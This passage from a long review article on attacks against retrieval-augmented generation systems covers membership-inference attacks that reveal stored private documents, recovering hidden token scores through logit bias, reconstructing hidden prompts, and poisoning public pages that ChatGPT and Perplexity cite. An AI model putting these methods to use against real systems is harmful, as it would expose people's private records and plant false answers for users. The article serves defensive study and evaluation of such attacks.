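and the score is 0.36. Now take a document that isn't stored but has close relatives in the collection, which give Yes a probability of 0.70 for the original and 0.68 for the altered text. On the first question alone it would outrank the stored document, 0.70 to 0.68, but its score is only 0.02.

The formula is a simplification, because an ordinary RAG system gives the generator all the passages in one input, but it still predicts the results fairly well. Leaving out the second question lowered the AUC by about 7 points out of 100.

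An attacker who sees only text can use the same idea by counting a document as stored if the answer changes from Yes to No. In the example, a generator that answers Yes above 0.5 would change its answer for the stored document. But if the similar documents each gave Yes a probability of 0.9, the two values would be 0.92 and 0.56. The difference would still be 0.36, but the answer would be Yes both times, so the text-only attacker would miss the document.

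Gao and colleagues tested both versions on five RAG systems with different retrievers and generators, using the HealthCareMagic messages and a collection of papers on COVID-19. Half of the test documents were stored, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy, along with the results of their re-run of the attack by Anderson and colleagues.

| Attack | Data | Log-probabilities and labelled documents | Text only |
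|---|---|---|---|
| DCMI | Medical | 74.2% | 69.0% |
| DCMI | COVID-19 | 73.2% | 68.5% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Medical | 64.7% | 57.2% |
| Anderson and colleagues | COVID-19 | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Access to log-probabilities added about 5 points to DCMI and 8 to the older attack. Asking the second question helped more, since text-only DCMI beat the older attack even with log-probabilities available to the latter. DCMI did best with log-probabilities and Flan-T5 as the generator, reaching 94% accuracy and an AUC of 0.97.

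The researchers also tested an attacker who sees log-probabilities but knows no stored documents, only documents of the same kind that are not stored. This attacker's accuracy was typically 1 to 3 points lower than with the full set of labels. Most of the 5 points therefore seem to come from the log-probabilities rather than from knowing some stored documents.

The third attacker's threshold would be a poor choice in practice, though, because it is the upper quartile of the absent documents' scores, which gives a false positive rate of about 25%. If 1 candidate in 100 were stored, fewer than 4% of the documents it flagged would actually be stored, even if the attack found every stored document. The researchers measured only accuracy and AUC on evenly split sets, which don't reveal this problem.

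Gao and colleagues also attacked Dify and MaxKB, two widely used platforms for building RAG applications. They filled their own installations with the HealthCareMagic messages, so no real users' data was at risk. DCMI was right for 61.9% of documents on Dify and 74.2% on MaxKB, compared with 51.8% and 53.6% for the older attack. These results show that an attack can work on real software using only the text of the answers, though only to a limited extent on Dify. Because neither attack used log-probabilities, the tests provide no evidence about log-probabilities on deployed systems.

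### Defences that change the words but not the probabilities

The simplest defence is to instruct the generator to refuse questions about what its context contains. Anderson and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, first putting only the instruction in the system prompt, the part of the input reserved for the operator, and then putting the retrieved documents there too.

| Data | Defence | AUC, text only | AUC, log-probabilities | TPR with no false positives, log-probabilities |
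|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 0.89 | 0.96 | 73% |
| Medical | Instruction in system prompt | 0.74 | 0.51 | 13% |
| Medical | Instruction and documents in system prompt | 0.54 | 0.74 | 30% |
| Enron | None | 0.79 | 0.83 | 28% |
| Enron | Instruction in system prompt | 0.77 | 0.77 | 32% |
| Enron | Instruction and documents in system prompt | 0.51 | 0.92 | 49% |

With the documents moved, the text-only attack on the emails did no better than guessing, labelling 1% of stored emails and 1% of absent ones as stored. The gray-box attack reached an AUC of 0.92, higher than the 0.83 it had achieved with no defence. An operator who tested only the text would therefore wrongly conclude that the defence had worked.

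Llama probably output No for nearly every query, but with a lower probability when the email was stored. Suppose it gives No a probability of 0.97 for a stored email and 0.9999 for an absent one. The user sees No both times, but the logits are 3.48 and 9.21, which a classifier can easily tell apart.

The attacker learns less when the generator actually refuses to answer. With only the instruction in the system prompt, Llama replied "unanswerable" to 97% of the questions about medical messages, and the gray-box AUC fell to 0.51. Those replies didn't contain Yes or No, so the attacker had no log-probability for either word. An interface that also lists the probabilities of words the generator didn't choose might show how likely Yes was, but the researchers didn't test an attacker with that access.

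Anderson and colleagues recommend the second version, because text-only attacks are more common and take less effort. Their advice is sensible if the operator also withholds log-probabilities. If users can see them, the results for both datasets favour the first version.

The defensive instruction can also make a text-only attack more useful. Flan-UL2 never replied "unanswerable", but the instruction still changed its answers. On the medical data, the attack's FPR fell from at least 61%, depending on the wording of the question, to 2%, while its TPR fell from 100% to 67%. If 1 candidate in 100 is stored, the share of positives that are correct rises from under 2% to about 25%.

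Changing the generator's input seems to be a more reliable defence than changing its output. When Li and colleagues had the system reword each query before retrieval, the AUC of their attack, S²MIA, which uses token probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.56 on Natural Questions. Telling the generator to summarise the documents in its own words reduced the AUC to 0.60. The attack was barely better than guessing against either defence, although Li and colleagues describe it as bypassing both.

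Against the text-only version of DCMI, an instruction lowered the AUC only from 0.75 to 0.71. Rewording the query lowered it to 0.56. Replacing the retrieved documents with short statements of how the people and things in them are related lowered it to 0.52, probably because this removed the adjectives and adverbs that DCMI alters. Gao and colleagues didn't repeat these tests with log-probabilities. Rewording the query and replacing the documents both happen before the generator computes any probabilities, so they should also weaken the version of the attack that uses log-probabilities, though they would make ordinary answers somewhat worse.

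Arzanipour and colleagues propose a defence with a formal guarantee, in which the retriever adds random noise to the similarity scores before it picks the top k documents. They apply differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing any one document hardly changes the probability of any output. If the retriever meets this standard, so does everything computed from its results, including log-probabilities.

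This guarantee is hard to meet. When a question contains a document's full text, a useful retriever returns the document if it is stored and cannot return it otherwise. The guarantee requires these two cases to look almost the same, so the retriever would have to return the stored document very rarely. The noise needed for this would also spoil ordinary searches, at least if the system passes the documents to the generator word for word.

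Withholding log-probabilities burdens the operator much less, but an attacker may still be able to estimate them. If the system picks its words at random according to their probabilities, the attacker can repeat the question and count the answers. In the example above, a stored email gets a Yes 3% of the time, so 100 repetitions would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one Yes. For an absent email, the chance is about 1%. This method fails if the system always picks the most likely word, and an operator could easily notice someone asking the same question 100 times.

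Researchers are working on less direct estimates. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) aims to recover the signal from generated text alone, although it targets a model's training data rather than a searched collection. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) studied systems that retrieve worked examples to show the generator. Their first attack estimates the missing probabilities with a reference model. Their second uses no reference model and works better.

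### Asking ordinary questions instead

A question that quotes a whole document and asks whether the system has it is easy to recognise as an attack. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the questions used by Anderson and colleagues, and it flagged all of them. The Interrogation Attack, which Naseh, Peng and colleagues propose, asks about facts in the document, and GPT-4o flagged 1.2% of its questions.

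The attacker has a language model write 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without the document. Each one starts with a short description of the subject, to help the retriever find the right text. A second language model, which can see the document, supplies the correct answers. The attacker then scores the system's replies:

score = (correct answers − λ × replies of "I don't know") / number of questions

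The constant λ sets the penalty for not knowing the answer, which suggests more strongly than a wrong answer that the document is missing. The attacker doesn't need log-probabilities or documents known to be stored, but does need some documents of the same kind that are not stored, to choose a threshold.

Naseh and colleagues tested this on three collections of scientific and medical papers with four small generators, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The system reworded every question before searching, a defence that had nearly stopped S²MIA. The AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.995. On the two larger collections, Anderson and colleagues' text-only attack was right 77% and 81% of the time with Llama 3.1, but only 52 to 55% of the time with the other three generators.

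They also report the TPR at a fixed FPR of 1%, which is more informative when the list of candidates is long. It ranged from 26% to 91% and averaged 62%. With 100 stored documents among 10,000 candidates, the average TPR would give 62 true positives and 99 false ones, so 39% of positives would be correct. That is much better than the 5% for a single question without log-probabilities, and not far below the pessimistic estimate of 55% for a single question with them. The comparison is rough because the studies used different documents and generators.

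The attack works less well when the generator can answer the questions without the document. This was more common with Llama 3.1 and with the COVID-19 papers, where the true-positive rate was 29% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Private records should be harder to guess than published research, which would help the attacker, but none of the three collections contained private records.

At thirty questions per document, checking 10,000 candidates would take 300,000 questions, compared with 10,000 for an attacker who reads the log-probability of a single Yes or No. Writing the questions and answers with language models would cost up to about $200, at the researchers' estimate of less than two cents per document, so an operator's rate limits would probably be a greater obstacle than the money.

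Attacks from 2026 need fewer questions. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) ask five open questions about each document, split the replies into individual claims, and use another model to check which claims follow from the document. A detailed reply contains several claims, so it reveals more than a Yes or No. They report an AUC of up to 0.991, compared with 0.915 for the Interrogation Attack. With Phi-4 as the generator, the AUC stayed around 0.90 under every defence they tried, including rewording the queries and adding noise to the output.

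The questions were also hard to detect. GPT-4 caught about 6% of them, while a detector that looks for queries unusually similar to a single stored document caught more but wrongly flagged up to 88% of ordinary queries. In *E-MIA*, Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach, asking the system multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions about the document's exact figures, names and definitions. They argue that such details separate stored from absent documents better than similarity or perplexity does, because a generator can produce fluent, similar text without access to the original.

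Nguyen and colleagues dismiss gray-box attacks as impractical, but some of the access they count as gray-box goes well beyond log-probabilities, such as the ability to switch retrieval off and compare the answers. How practical it is to obtain a single log-probability depends on the interface. With it, an attacker needs one or two questions per document instead of five or thirty, but those questions quote the document and are much easier to detect.

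## What commercial systems and interfaces let an attacker see

A user of a finished RAG product normally sees the answer and perhaps a list of sources. Log-probabilities go to the product's developer, if the model's provider offers them. Few attackers can therefore probably read the target's log-probabilities, but an account is often enough to see its sources.

### Which models return log-probabilities

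OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference for one of the company's developer interfaces, still includes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token. A related setting lists the most likely alternatives at each position, up to a maximum of 20 according to a user in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Such a list would show a membership attacker how likely Yes had been even when the generator answered No. Support for settings varies by model, according to the reference, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer.

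*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* describes a developer who had to give up log-probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, later tried newer models and posted code that ran them with reasoning turned off.

| Model | Log-probability of the chosen token | Two or more candidates per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | No |
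| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes, up to the 5 tested |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | Server error |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Server error |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | Server error at first, later worked with 20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not reported | Server error with 20 |

One user also quoted an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. A model may therefore return them only when the developer has turned reasoning off. These informal tests date from around March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI may have fixed the errors since.

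OpenAI is also retiring the older models used in many of the experiments described so far. The shutdown dates for its GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 text models are all 14 January 2027 or earlier.

There is less evidence about other providers. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin asked about an error with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the reply was that Google did not yet support log-probabilities through Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface. That reply doesn't cover Gemini's own interface, and the model is now old. Anthropic's interface had no log-probability option as of 2025. This evidence doesn't establish what either company's newest models return.

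Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute the probability of every token in its vocabulary. Whether users see those probabilities depends on the operator, or on the hosting company if the operator rents the model.

### Who receives the numbers

In a typical RAG product, the operator's software sends the question and the retrieved passages to the generator through the operator's own account. The generator returns its reply to the operator's server, with log-probabilities if the operator requested them, and the server usually passes on only the text. An outsider would see the log-probabilities only if the operator forwarded them, for example through an interface sold to other businesses. An employee with access to the developer account could also see them.

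An attacker can open a developer account with the provider the product uses, which helps more with poisoning than with membership inference. To test a poisoned document, the attacker can put a draft and the product's displayed sources into a prompt and see how the same generator responds. This might avoid much of the loss of effectiveness seen when attackers tuned documents on a different generator, although the attacker would still have to guess the operator's instructions. Membership inference needs token probabilities that depend on whether a private document is in the operator's collection, and the attacker cannot get those from a separate account.

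Even with the right generator, measuring the probability of a chosen false answer takes some work, because the interface gives probabilities only for the tokens the model writes and perhaps a few alternatives, which may not include the false answer. OpenAI used to let developers obtain log-probabilities for text they supplied themselves, but it removed that option in 2023, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

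Reasoning may also make log-probabilities less informative. Suppose a model's hidden reasoning ends with the conclusion that an email is not in its context, and the model then answers No. Given that reasoning, No might have a probability of 0.9999 whether or not the email is stored. Any uncertainty would have appeared earlier, in the probabilities of the hidden tokens.

### Measuring a score that the interface hides

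Removing log-probabilities from the reply doesn't necessarily hide them, because some interfaces let developers make particular tokens more or less likely. OpenAI still documents a setting that adds a developer-chosen bias between −100 and 100 to a token's logit, or raw score, before the model samples a token.

Suppose the generator always picks the highest-scoring token. It answers No to a membership question, and the hidden score for Yes is 3.48 lower than the score for No. The answer stays No if the attacker adds a bias of 3.47 to Yes but changes to Yes with a bias of 3.49, so the attacker can measure the gap using only the text of the answers. A search that starts with a range of 0–100 and halves it with each query finds the gap to within 0.01 in 14 queries. Because e^3.48 ≈ 32, the attacker knows that No was about 32 times as likely as Yes. If no other word was plausible, Yes had a probability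 of about 3%.

Carlini and colleagues developed faster versions of this measurement. If the interface shows log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, an attacker can add a large bias to four chosen tokens and push them all into that list with one query. The attacker then subtracts the bias to get the four tokens' original scores relative to the fifth token. The next table compares how many queries each method needs per hidden score and how precisely it recovers that score.

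| What the interface allows | Queries per score | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities and a free choice of bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One log-probability and a bias of only −1 or 0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No log-probabilities, free choice of bias, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| No log-probabilities, free choice of bias, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the log-probabilities therefore raised the number of queries about fifteenfold but did not prevent the attack.

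### From scores to weights

Carlini and colleagues used the recovered scores to work out part of the model itself. In its last step, a language model multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix of weights W, which gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · h

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h has only a few thousand entries. If h has 2,048 entries, every list of 100,000 logits the model can produce is a linear combination of the same 2,048 lists. An attacker who collects logits for many different prompts will find about 2,048 independent lists, and every later list will be a combination of those. The number of independent lists is the length of h, known as the model's width. The attacker can also recover W from the same data, up to an unknown linear transformation.

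With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five of its models in early 2024. They recovered the last layer of two small models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full last layer of these two would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

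An attacker who recovers only the last layer still lacks white-box access to the generator, because they can't run the rest of the model or compute gradients through it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering this layer and no obvious way to recover more. For an attack on a RAG system, the hidden scores would be more useful than the recovered weights.

### What providers changed

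OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The paper doesn't list the changes, but it suggests defences such as rejecting requests that combine a token bias with log-probabilities, adding noise to the scores, and replacing the bias setting with a list of banned tokens.

OpenAI's current reference describes both the logit-bias and log-probability settings and doesn't mention a ban on combining them, but that doesn't show that the attack still works. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* believes that OpenAI calculates the reported log-probabilities separately to hide information. If the reported values ignore the bias, the attacker can no longer push chosen tokens into the top five and read their scores. The slower method, in which the attacker watches for the answer to change, would still work.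 *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) still described OpenAI's interface as open to that method.

The slower method is probably less reliable on reasoning models because their hidden reasoning can differ between runs, so the answer might change for reasons unrelated to the bias. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* also notes that these models are not supposed to accept the temperature setting, which developers use to make answers more repeatable.

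Ordinary users of a RAG product can't set a token bias. They can only repeat a question and count the answers, as in the earlier example of a stored email. A developer can do this more easily, because OpenAI allows up to 128 answers per request.

### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

The generator's probabilities depend on its whole prompt, including the operator's instructions and the retrieved passages, so an attacker might be able to recover the prompt from the probabilities. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to do this, using a method they call PILS.

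Their attacker can obtain the log-probabilities of a fixed set of tokens at every step of the generator's answer. They need roughly as many tokens as the hidden vector h has entries, because of the same structure that Carlini and colleagues exploited. If wᵢ is the row of W for token i, the difference between two log-probabilities is

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Enough of these differences give the attacker all the information in h, without the rest of the vocabulary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker needs about 4,600 log-probabilities per step instead of 100,277. A second language model, trained on 2 million prompts, takes the vectors from successive steps as input and generates an estimate of the hidden prompt.

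The table shows how often each method guessed the hidden prompt exactly. The results for the earlier methods and in the first PILS column all come from tests on Llama 2 Chat. Both PILS columns use a model trained on 16 steps of output and tested on 32.

| Hidden prompts | Earlier method, text only | Earlier method, log-probabilities | PILS, Llama 2 Chat | PILS, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
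| Same kind as in training | 21.1% | 23.4% | 45.4% | 32.6% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 8.2% | 56.7% | 21.6% |
| Requests from a dataset on helpfulness and harm | 1.2% | 6.6% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

Training on more steps and reading 64 steps at test time raised the rates on Llama 2 Chat to 51.1%, 60.5% and 13.0%. The lower rates on Llama 3.1 suggest that results vary a lot between models. Both models are now old. Nazir and colleagues also report recovering system messages well, which hold an operator's instructions.

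These prompts were single instructions or requests, whereas a RAG system's prompt may contain several long passages, so the results don't show that an attacker could recover retrieved documents this way. The number of queries would also be a problem when the interface hides most of the probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attacker would need roughly 4,600 values at each of 32 steps, or about 147,000 in total. At the rates Carlini and colleagues measured, collecting them would take about 37,000 queries with five visible log-probabilities and 545,000 with none. Asking the system to print its retrieved text, as in *FlippedRAG*, would take far fewer queries if the operator doesn't block it.

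Exposed log-probabilities have also helped in attacks on models' safety training. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one such attack on a commercial model in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*.

### Sources that show an attacker where to publish

RAG products often display far more about retrieval than about the generator's probabilities. A CtrlRAG attacker can use the displayed sources to test edits, but the sources can also help an attacker who does no testing. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a product that cites LinkedIn, Reddit or Wikipedia to earn users' trust also reveals which sites it retrieves from, and anyone can publish on some of these.

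In this attack, the attacker knows neither the retriever nor the users' questions. The attacker collects documents from a cited site that accepts uploads and has a language model rewrite them with false facts. The model reverses relationships between people and things and swaps some names, but keeps much of the original vocabulary so that a word-matching retriever will still find the text. The attacker then publishes the altered versions on the same site.

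Choi and colleagues first tested this offline, using Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. They altered copies of a random share of the documents in each collection and added them alongside the originals. On HotpotQA, the system's accuracy fell by up to about 21% with Contriever and by 2 to 4% with the other retrievers. On Natural Questions, it fell by about 10% with BM25 and by 2 to 5% with the others. The effect was modest on most retrievers, as expected from an attack that doesn't target particular questions.

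They then tested the live versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity. For some questions, they invented people and published pages about them on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger. After checking that both products answered correctly, they published altered versions of the pages. They did the same for rare species, about which other people had already published genuine information.

| Questions about | Product | Altered pages retrieved | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
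|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Invented people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

This is some of the best evidence that an outsider can influence a commercial product, because the researchers used only public sites and the products found the pages themselves. But we can't infer much about well-documented subjects from the results for invented people. The researchers had written both the true and the false accounts, so nothing else on the web could contradict the false ones.

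The results for rare species are more informative and much weaker. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions per row. The 15-point drop may therefore represent only three answers. In one published example, Perplexity reported that its sources disagreed about the shape of a frog's snout. That answer was less useful than the original, but it did not present the false claim as fact.

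The wording of the questions may also have affected the results. One question assumed the false version by asking which initiative an invented architect had opposed, although in the original account he had supported it. This could have made the altered page easier to retrieve and its claim easier to accept. On the other hand, the prompt told the products to compare sources and prefer reliable ones, which ordinary users may not do.

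### A test on Alibaba's platform

Some platforms also tell customers which models they use. *CPA-RAG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacked a RAG system on Alibaba's BaiLian platform and named all its main components: Alibaba's text-embedding-v2 for search, GTE for reranking the results, and Qwen3 for writing the answer. The researchers call this a black-box test because they could not see inside the models. But an attacker who knows the embedding model's name may be able to buy vectors from the same vendor and search with those, as in the attack on OpenAI's embedding model.

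In CPA-RAG, several language models write and revise a passage that supports a false answer. The attacker scores each draft on public retrievers (Contriever, ANCE and DPR), without using the target's vectors. A draft must be about as similar to the question as a passage with the question copied into it, and it must make a test generator give the false answer without mentioning the correct one.

In offline tests, the researchers inserted five passages per question and counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared in the output. They compared CPA-RAG with both versions of PoisonedRAG, averaging the results over eight generators.

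| Collection | Passages retrieved | Copied question | PoisonedRAG, white-box | CPA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5 | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 10 | 87% | 86% | 90% |
| MS MARCO | 5 | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| MS MARCO | 10 | 78% | 72% | 84% |

CPA-RAG's success rate was 0 to 6 points higher than that of passages containing copied questions, so the surrogate retrievers and repeated rewriting added only a little. They helped more with avoiding detection. A filter for duplicate text lowered CPA-RAG's success rate by 6.5 points on average, compared with 19.2 for the passages containing copied questions.

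For the BaiLian test, Li and colleagues put five passages per question directly into the system's collection of 9,175 entries. They don't say who set up the system or owned the collection. Being able to insert text suggests that they controlled the collection or had its owner's cooperation, so the test doesn't show that an outsider could have inserted the passages. One co-author worked at Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate that also funded the research.

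The paper gives a worked example for this test but no success rate. When asked where Aeneas went when he left Carthage, the system answered "Rome" instead of "Italy", and the attack also worked with web search switched on. The error is fairly mild, since Rome is in Italy and Roman legend traces the city's origins to Aeneas. The paper also doesn't compare the attack with a copied question, which might have worked just as well in such a small collection.

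Li and colleagues describe the platform's models as entirely different from those they used to prepare the passages. That is true of the retriever, but one of their writing models, Qwen-Max, is from the same family as the platform's Qwen3. The example shows that a document can get through a commercial embedding model and reranker and change an answer, but not how often this happens or how well the attack transfers to an unrelated generator.

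The table summarises who controlled each part of these tests.

| Test | Who built the system | Who inserted the documents | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, ChatGPT | OpenAI | The researchers | Published pages on public sites |
| Choi and colleagues, Perplexity | Perplexity | The researchers | Published pages on public sites |
| Li and colleagues, BaiLian | Alibaba's platform; not stated who set up the system | The researchers | Added passages directly to the collection |

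### What withholding these signals would cost

Developers use log-probabilities to estimate how confident a model is. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of answers with a probability of 0.8 are correct, and a developer can send less certain answers to a person for checking. Log-probabilities also let researchers evaluate changes too small to affect the text. The developer who lost them on moving to GPT-5 mini had been using them for confidence scores and asked the forum for an alternative. One option is to ask the same question 20 times and measure how often the answers agree, but that requires generating 20 answers instead of one.

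Developers also use token biases for legitimate purposes, such as restricting a model to the labels in a classification task. Replacing them with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of these uses and, according to Carlini and colleagues, still stop their attack. They expect that hiding the scores completely will be difficult, partly because developers want them and partly because attackers may find other ways to infer them.

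These drawbacks arise when a provider withholds the information from developers. A product's operator can still use log-probabilities internally while hiding them from users, few of whom would miss them. Hiding them would remove the most direct signal for a membership attack but do little against poisoning, because attackers can prepare documents on open models.

Hiding citations would hurt users much more. Without them, users can't see that an answer rests on a new LinkedIn profile, which would give them a reason to doubt it. Citations also help the operator trace a false answer to the document that caused it.

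Hiding sources would also have a limited security benefit. It would make it harder to train an imitation surrogate or test edits, but Choi and colleagues' attacker needs to know only which public sites a product reads. An attacker could guess many of these, or test a site by publishing a page there about an invented person and asking the product about that person. An operator could instead show the sources in random order, which would hide their ranking but keep them visible to users. However, CtrlRAG's later variant doesn't need the ranking.

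A product's end users would lose very little if the operator hid the embedding model's name from them. Developers choosing a platform do need to know which model it uses, because the model affects which languages the system handles well. Hiding the name also offers little protection when the operator has kept a well-known default.
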